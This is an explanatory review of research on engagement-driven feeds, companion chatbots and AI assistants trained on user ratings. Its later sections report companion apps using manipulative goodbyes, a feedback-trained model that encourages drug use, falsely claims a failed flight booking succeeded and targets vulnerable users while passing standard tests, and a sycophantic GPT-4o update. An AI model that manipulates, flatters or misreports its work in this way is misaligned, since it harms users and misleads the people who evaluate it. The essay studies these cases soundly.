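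Users reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may dislike bad news and posts that contradict their preconceptions. People may therefore enjoy a feed less even when it is better for their thinking or their society.

The evidence on whether hostile posts increase use is also mixed. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes a browser-extension experiment on rude, disrespectful and hostile posts. Stray and colleagues cite it as causal evidence that such content raises engagement. But Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that one redesigned feed reduced toxicity without making the platform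 less enjoyable. That feed demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive conversation. The researchers compared it with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one over two months.

#### Collective traps

People may also use a product mainly because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). A student who leaves Instagram by herself may miss jokes, invitations and news about her friends. If all her friends left too, she would miss much less. In a collective trap, people keep using a product they would prefer didn't exist, because being the only one without it is worse.

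Ordinary measures of demand can't detect this, because they ask what a product is worth to someone while everyone else keeps using it. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a student would be happiest if nobody used TikTok, and we count that outcome as $0 a month. Using it along with her classmates is $10 worse for her than that, and staying off it while they use it is $50 worse. Two questions about payment then give very different answers:

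1. How much would someone have to pay her to leave for a month while her classmates stay? The answer is $40, the difference between losing $50 and losing $10. By the standard measure, TikTok is worth $40 a month to her.
2. How much would someone have to pay her if everyone left, including her? She wouldn't need any payment. She would give up $10 of her own money to make it happen.

With ordinary demand, the two answers are the same. If the student values a music service at $40 for the music, and doesn't care who else uses it, she would need $40 to give it up in either case. When the answers differ, the gap comes from how much she would mind being left out.

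Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with real money at stake and found that both platforms benefited the students by the standard measure. The estimated benefit became a loss once they counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms. Some active users preferred a world without the platform they were using. Bursztyn and colleagues say the same thing can happen outside technology, for example with luxury brands, where not owning one can mark a person as low-status.

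The trap helps explain why a rival app can't always win a student over with a better feed, since her classmates would still be on the old one. She may understand her situation and have good self-control, and still keep an app she wishes nobody had. A screen-time limit would do little for her, because she would need a way to leave together with other people.

A collective trap can exist without anyone manipulating users and without a clever algorithm. Evidence of such a trap supports the claim that companies can profit from choices people regret, but it is weaker evidence on whether companies change what people value. College students are also unusually likely to share a social life with other users of the same apps, so the results may not apply to a retired person who watches gardening videos.

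### Does ranking change political attitudes?

Researchers have studied political attitudes more closely than most other beliefs. Many measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards people who support another party. They often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel about each party's supporters.

The best-known experiments found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the results, published in 2023, showed that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments limited reshared posts, reduced content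 from politically like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. Stray and colleagues report that these also failed to change a range of political attitudes.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues made a more targeted change. They used a language model to score political posts on X for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as polarizing if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

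A total of 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024. The first three days were a baseline period with no changes. A browser extension then pushed polarizing posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent. In a separate test, it inserted more of these posts into people's feeds, which increased the number they saw by 23 per cent. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

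People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. These are small changes on a 100-degree scale, and Piccardi and colleagues make them sound large by comparing them with about three years of rising hostility in America. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. But the result is more believable because reducing and increasing exposure moved feelings in opposite directions.

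About three-quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. A ranking can therefore influence people without their knowing how. This matters for autonomy because people can hardly ask whether they endorse an influence they can't see.

#### Switching the algorithm on and off

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X may explain Meta's null results. Initially, about three-quarters of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment switched some people in each direction and left others on the feed they already had, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

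Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of views about policy and current events, compared with people who kept the chronological feed. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't, and 41 per cent had a negative view of President Zelensky of Ukraine, compared with 33 per cent. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected people's party loyalty or their hostility to the other party.

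Part of the explanation may be that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, and after some weeks they were more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that even a chronological feed would then have shown these users 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts. If an algorithm changes whom people follow, turning it off later won't undo its influence. Meta's experiment tested only what happens when people lose an algorithmic feed, so it could have missed an effect that happened years earlier.

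This explanation is plausible but unproven. Gauthier and colleagues didn't switch anyone to the algorithm and back, so they didn't directly observe whether the new opinions would last. The change also appeared only among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. These people were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who turn down an algorithmic feed may also differ in personality.

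A shift to the right also does not show that commercial incentives were responsible. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on what the platform's owner prefers, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous year. A ranking could favour conservative posts because the owner wants it to, or because those posts get more engagement. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, so his preferences are an incomplete explanation. Some people may also have changed their views because they read a good argument, which is an ordinary part of thinking even if software selected the post.

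#### Why the results differ

Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment on several platforms. The five rankings they tested reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations overall. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, because they felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The effect on the index was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the index was one of ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would pass that test by chance. The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, which is some reassurance. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general, but their empathy for opponents and their support for partisan violence didn't change detectably.

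| Experiment | Platform | Length of the change | What the researchers changed | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | Up to three months | Turned the algorithm off | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | One week | Moved hostile political posts down or up | Feelings about the other party changed by about 2 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Seven weeks | Turned the algorithm on or off | Turning it on made opinions more conservative but did not affect polarization |
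| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to six months | Promoted constructive posts, news or both sides' views | The gap in feelings about the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees |

Duration explains little of the disagreement, since the shortest experiment found an effect and the three-month one on Facebook and Instagram didn't. The changes the researchers made to the feeds probably matter more. A chronological feed doesn't favor provocative posts, but it still shows hostile posts from the accounts a person follows. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts they were studying, which tests the effect of those posts more directly.

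What the studies measured explains some of the remaining difference between the X and Meta results. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on recent events, but not in party loyalty, which many people have held for decades. The platform probably matters too, since people use X for politics more than they use most other platforms for it. But nobody has yet repeated the experiment of turning the algorithm on with Facebook or Instagram users, so it is too early to say that Meta's feeds have less influence than X's.

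Like ordinary measures of demand, all four experiments could miss the effects of changing a whole platform, because each altered some people's feeds and left the platform as a whole much as it was. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians, journalists and influencers might write different posts to suit it. Friends of a less polarized person might also see fewer hostile posts from her. The total effect of engagement-based ranking could therefore be considerably larger than these experiments show. But the size of that difference is a guess, and the possibility is not evidence that algorithms ruined politics.

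### Mood and deeper values

Feeds can change how people feel while they are reading. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer polarizing posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, while seeing more of them raised anger by about the same amount. Sadness changed in a similar way. But when the researchers later asked participants about their emotions over the whole week, they found no significant difference. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing over seven weeks, and neither did Stray and colleagues in their longer experiment.

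People in these experiments had different feeds but all kept using the same platforms, so the results are evidence about ranking. They don't rule out a lasting effect of social media on mood, because they can't show how people would feel if they spent the time with friends instead. The 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook was a better test of that, and it found an improvement in wellbeing.

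There is much less research on deeper values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. They used a standard psychological list of 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and concern for nature. They ranked the values by how important each user said they were, then measured how well that ranking matched the content of the user's feed. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match, 0 no relationship and −1 exactly the reverse.

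The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average score of 0.30. But when the algorithm chose which of those accounts' posts to promote, the score was −0.15, meaning it tended to promote posts expressing values people said they cared about less. The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, Democrats again had a negative score, while Republicans had a very slightly positive one.

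Arguments between users may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less closely, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A woman who cares about nature might reply angrily to a post that mocks environmentalists, and the algorithm could then show her more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that this happens. Their data on which posts people engaged with came from only 149 participants, and they say future work should test the explanation with an experiment.

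Experiments have measured the effects of social media on time use, mood and political attitudes, but none of them shows whether a recommender system has changed what people fundamentally care about. Someone may give immigration a higher priority after seven weeks on X and still value fairness and tradition as much as she did before. A feed full of posts she disagrees with may also leave her values unchanged, or make her hold them more firmly.

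University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the university of one of the researchers, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than a several-week experiment allows. Deeper values may also change slowly. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's values repeatedly over years while some of them used different feeds. They would also have trouble finding participants whose values could not already have been influenced by a decade of algorithmic feeds.

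## What does companion AI do to its users?

A companion chatbot, unlike a feed, writes its own side of a conversation. Many people use it for something closer to friendship than entertainment, so they have more to lose if the product changes.

Researchers have tested chatbots in several randomized trials, most lasting two to four weeks. The average effects are small. The evidence on whether chatbots make people more or less lonely is mixed, partly because the studies compare chatbot use with different things.

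### How a companion keeps a relationship going

A companion usually has a persona. Character.AI's users can talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors or characters they invented. Replika gives each user a single companion, which it markets as "the AI companion who cares".

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot makes separate chats feel like a relationship. It talks about its own feelings, identifies and mirrors the user's, and remembers what she has told it. If she mentions on Monday that she is dreading an interview and the chatbot asks on Wednesday how it went, the two conversations become part of a shared history. Xu and colleagues don't think any one of these features is deceptive, but together the features invite her to understand the exchange as she would a human relationship.

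A companion can also message a user first. A notification saying it has been thinking about her gives her a reason to open the app when she hadn't planned to. None of the trials discussed below tested unprompted messages, so we can only guess how much they matter.

Most AI companion companies earn more when people keep using their apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examined six popular apps. Five sold premium extras, and three of those five also showed advertisements. Advertisements give a company a reason to lengthen sessions, and subscriptions give it a reason to do whatever makes users renew. If one of the paid extras is a closer relationship, such as a romantic one, the company also has a reason to make the free version feel slightly less close than users want.

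General-purpose assistants have become friendlier too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had a language model score 100 AI models from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes joking, claiming to have emotions and showing a personal interest in the user. The average score rose by about one point a year between 2023 and 2025.

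### Who talks to chatbots for company?

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, commissioned surveys of about 2,000 adults and 2,000 children in August and September 2026. According to its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 12 per cent of adults who use chatbots had interacted with an AI character, and half of that group felt emotionally connected to one. So about 6 per cent of adult chatbot users felt connected, and only about 2 per cent felt "very" connected.

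Among 8- to 17-year-olds, 81 per cent had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64 per cent of adults. Only 9 per cent of these young users had turned to one for company or someone to talk to, while more than half had used one for schoolwork.

Another British survey seems to show far more companionship, but it counts ChatGPT as an AI companion. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports the survey, which McStay and Vian Bakir carried out in 2025 with 1,009 users of AI companions aged 13 to 18. About 79 per cent of the teenagers they screened had used an AI companion. Most used ChatGPT (78 per cent), and their main reason was to get advice. Only about 5 per cent gave romance or sex as a reason.

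The surveys covered different ages, but much of the gap between 9 and 79 per cent probably comes from what each counted as companionship. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to apologize to a friend might count as a companion user in one survey but not say in the other that she uses it for company. The higher figure is therefore a poor measure of how many teenagers have a relationship with a chatbot, though some do seem to have one. Just over half of the teenagers in Bakir and McStay's survey had confided something serious to an AI at least once, and 7 per cent were withdrawing into these relationships. Two-thirds said that AI had no effect on their friendships.

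Surveys suggest that studying only Replika and its competitors would miss most of the people who confide in AI. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their sample of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. Only 4 per cent did so daily.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of the conversations they examined, and in more than half of the longest ones. The company learns from a farewell that the user is about to leave, while it can still try to persuade her to stay.

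De Freitas and colleagues tested how six apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish) respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then saying it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of them coded the replies.

PolyBuzz's companions replied manipulatively 59 per cent of the time, Talkie's 57 per cent, Replika's 31 per cent, Character.AI's 27 per cent and Chai's 14 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The average across all six apps was 31 per cent, or 37 per cent without Flourish.

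The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote the clingy replies or asked for them. A model playing a possessive boyfriend might produce them without being told to. But a company that leaves them in still benefits, and Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them.

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Participants then sent a farewell and received either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from a fictional company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

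| Tactic | What the companion wrote in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Saying she is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
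| Pressing her to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something she will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Holding her back | It grabs her by the arm and refuses to let her go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

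All five tactics kept people longer, but enjoyment wasn't the reason. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in response to the other tactics, because they stayed to tell the companion off. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 per cent they were polite about it. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight in the evening.

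The experiment is better evidence that a companion can exploit users' curiosity and good manners than that it can trap them. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so many may have had no strong wish to leave for the companion to override. The delay was also usually under two minutes. Losing a minute after every chat would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't change anyone's values.

It is more worrying that the most effective tactic may not drive customers away. Competition would discourage manipulation if people quit apps that used it, and the volunteers were much more inclined to quit an app that pleaded with them or held them back. But the hint kept them longest and left them only about as inclined to quit as an ordinary goodbye did, even though they recognized it as more manipulative. If real customers behave like these volunteers, a company could drop the crude tactics, keep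 the hint, and prolong use while losing few extra customers. The volunteers were reacting to a single imagined message, though, and someone who meets the same trick every night might tire of it.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials so far. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. All nine resulting groups used a chatbot.

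In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The analysis accounted for loneliness at the start, but that can't rule out the effect of events during the trial, such as a breakup, that could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to chat.

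On average, participants also became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes.

Random assignment does allow fair comparisons between the versions. The clearest result is that a friendlier design increased use. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40 per cent more than the 4.4 minutes for people given text. The voice groups also finished less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though one might fear the opposite from a more humanlike product. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

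These differences are tiny, less than a twentieth of a point for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. They also come from an analysis that adjusts for how long people used the chatbot. Because the version affected how long people used it, the adjustment may remove part of the effect or introduce a bias. The trial gives better evidence about what increases use than about what makes people lonely.

#### Liking it less and missing it more

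Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the chatbot was. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that makes a language model act more like a friend when added to its internal activity and more coldly when subtracted. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions, from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet people who used the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew slightly over the month. The warm versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to mental or social health after four weeks.

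They compare this to a pattern in addiction, where people want something more while enjoying it less. If chatbots cause that, it would seriously threaten autonomy, because someone could keep returning to a companion she no longer thinks is worth her time. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may have been like the sadness people feel at the end of a holiday. And enjoyment of the warm versions faded to roughly the level of the cold ones, so users hadn't come to dislike them.

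People liked the model most, and became most attached to it, when it was moderately warm. The warmest version put them off. A company trying to maximize liking or attachment would therefore stop well short of making its companion gush. Giving the model access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, which is surprising given how much companion companies rely on memory. Memory may matter more after a year of use than after a month.

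#### Evidence of relief

Other experiments are more favourable to companions. De Freitas and colleagues say their earlier research found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Participants chatted with one for 15 minutes a day over one week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming. Most people assigned to use a companion for a study don't seem to get hooked, though they may differ from those who seek one out.

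### Do chatbots replace other people?

A companion AI could relieve loneliness on a given evening but increase it over a year. Someone eating alone may feel better after chatting with it, but if the chats gradually replace phone calls to her sister, she may end up with less company. A one-week experiment would detect the relief but be too short to detect this later effect.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

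The associations are small, and they don't show which came first. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, so a person may have turned to Character.AI because her friends had moved away. More than 60 per cent of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and those who did may not be typical of the group. About a quarter of the respondents had stopped using Character.AI, which suggests that many people can stop using a companion when they want to.

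The best evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from users who mostly weren't looking for company. In a preprint, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, 84 per cent of whom used it mainly for productivity. They paid participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and used a browser extension to block access.

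Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. These participants also reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact, and they didn't work any less. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Such practical questions had given them a reason to talk to someone, and the assistant had removed that reason. An assistant could reduce its user's contact with others in this way even if it answers quickly, has no persona or clingy farewells, and isn't designed to keep people online.

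There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI, compared with about $6 for the others. In addition, 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74 per cent of the one-day group did, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. Overall mood and wellbeing didn't improve.

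People who used ChatGPT for longer each day gained no more from the break from it than lighter users did, which is a reason to doubt that heavy use explains the loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. People who had used ChatGPT for more months or years gained more than newer users, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it.

Two weeks after the break ended, people in the two-week group reported using AI less than people in the one-day group did. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that people would choose to use assistants less after time away from them.

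### Do people hand over their decisions?

Letting a chatbot decide how to live is different from losing time or human company to it. Xu and colleagues describe two ways a companion could weaken a user's judgement. She might gradually leave important choices to it, or it might influence her choices without her noticing. A woman who asks her companion to list the arguments for leaving her husband is still deciding for herself. If she asks it whether to leave, and follows its answer because it has been right before, she may no longer be deciding for herself.

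Some evidence suggests people begin to lean on chatbots in this way. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to discuss emotional matters with a chatbot relied on it more than people who discussed politics, by 7 points out of 100 in the first week and 10 in the fourth. Reliance meant wanting to take problems to the chatbot between sessions, following its advice or using information it gave.

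*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed people's views with a neutral one in a three-week trial. Participants discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers. They normally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but the affirming chatbot weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Its users were also more inclined to act on its advice. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral chatbot's users did, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7).

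Asking a chatbot for advice needn't reduce anyone's autonomy. Friends give bad advice too, and a teenager whose parents would be furious may think more clearly with a chatbot. Relying on it becomes a problem if she stops hearing from anyone who disagrees with her, because reflection often starts with an objection she wouldn't have thought of. However, the affirming chatbot didn't measurably reduce intellectual humility, and both trials measured what people said about their reliance and intentions, not how many decisions they handed over.

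Zhao and colleagues included a questionnaire about autonomy in their trial. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on it, and felt more competent by the same amount. Neither difference was significant when the break ended, and the autonomy difference is borderline once the researchers correct for testing several outcomes. Such questionnaires measure whether people feel free in what they do. Someone can feel free while acting on desires that a product has given her, so the higher autonomy score is only indirect evidence about whether users would endorse such desires.

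### How much should users' own accounts count?

Many users say that a companion has helped them. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 people, and many protested. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) object to observers treating the protests as a symptom of dangerous dependency. By their own accounts, these users knew what they had been talking to and had lost something that mattered to them. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions should presume people competent to interpret their own experience, and overrule them only with good grounds. They are particularly concerned about autistic and other neurodivergent people, whose ways of relating to others have often been dismissed as mistakes. They also write that some isolated users would have no one to talk to without AI.

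This argument is strong if autonomy depends on what people would endorse. If someone has thought about her companion, knows that a company profits from it and still wants it, that is the most direct evidence there is that she endorses it. Her grief at losing it doesn't show that she was wrong to want it, since people also grieve for pets and for homes they have had to leave. She also can't learn what the companion has done for her from the average result of a trial.

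But her account can't settle everything, because she may have come to approve of the companion partly through its influence, like the student who stops minding her late-night videos. She also can't easily tell what her life would have been like without it. Zhao and colleagues' participants probably hadn't thought of ChatGPT as keeping them from other people. A fair approach is to believe users about what they value in a companion and rely on experiments for effects they couldn't observe themselves.

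The case that companion AI benefits its users is strongest for isolated adults, at least in the short run. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that companions have given such people real support, and in some documented cases eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. In Ofcom's survey, 23 per cent of adult chatbot users felt supported by their chatbots, as did 34 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 and 39 per cent of those from minority ethnic groups. But users may feel supported by a chatbot even as they lose other support.

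The best experimental evidence of harm concerns long-standing users of general assistants, who seem to lose a little human contact. For people deeply involved with AI companions, the evidence is mostly correlational. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent on ChatGPT, but they may already have been more prone to attachment.

People worry most about children, and families have sued AI companies over teenagers' deaths, but these trials studied adults. Xu and colleagues suggest that a companion could shape what a child expects from relationships before she can question it. If she grows up thinking that a good friend is always available and never needs anything from her, no single conversation would reveal the problem, and she might never see it as one.

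## What changes when AI assistants depend on user approval or advertising?

Most people who use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT want help with a task rather than company. The firm behind the assistant still needs them to like it, which can influence the answers in two ways. The firm can train its model on users' ratings, which rewards answers that please people, or it can sell advertising in or beside the answers.

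### How a thumbs-up changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each of the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and appeal to users.

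OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each signal, and that choice can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about her bad business plan. With invented scores out of 10, a frank answer gets 9 for accuracy and 3 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 4 and 9. If accuracy counts for 70 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.5. If the two count equally, the flattering answer does, by 6.5 to 6.

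Companies have usually paid annotators to rate answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why a company might also want ratings from its own users: they rate answers for free, they may use the product more if they are satisfied, and their ratings can help the company fit answers to each person.

A model can exploit users more easily than the annotators who rate its answers. It normally has no information about the individual annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users talk about themselves, so a model can learn what works on people like them.

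### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used four kinds of conversation:

- A user tells a chatbot therapist that he wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs again.
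- A user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that she can't see.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question that reveals his own opinion.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the drug user, pretend that it had booked the flight, leave out the dangers of smoking and agree with extreme political views. It learned these behaviours because the simulated users rewarded them. For example, users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted that a booking had failed.

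In a second, more informative version of the therapy experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and encouraged their bad habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training would favour this targeting because a model can get more approval by treating users differently. If 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of good advice, a model that gives everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. In the experiment, the vulnerable users were often described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could still target them when their descriptions left this out.

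Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some cases. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the flight, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

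Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same as it had before training. Checking its conversations with typical users wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because those users got good advice.

No real people took part in these experiments, and the models were far weaker than today's. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and didn't make the model significantly more harmful. Their results show what training on user ratings can produce if some users reward bad behaviour, but they can't show how many real users do so or how often a company would fail to notice.

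### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A real case followed five months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

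OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first post, which the software developer Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI explained more briefly that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who had tried the new version liked it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

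OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. So OpenAI didn't intend the flattery, but it relied on a measure of approval that didn't distinguish good answers from pleasing ones, much as viewing time on a video platform doesn't show whether users are glad to be watching.

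The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings than it may seem, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and says only that each change may have contributed. Blatant flattery can evidently hurt a company more than it helps, since OpenAI acted within days and then promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over problems like this even when users seem happy.

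But this correction depended on people noticing the problem. Several journalists had told Willison they wanted to write about the model's behaviour. A model that was only a little too agreeable, or that flattered only the users who rewarded it, would attract far less attention.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions, whether taken or only considered, 49 per cent more often than people did. When given statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

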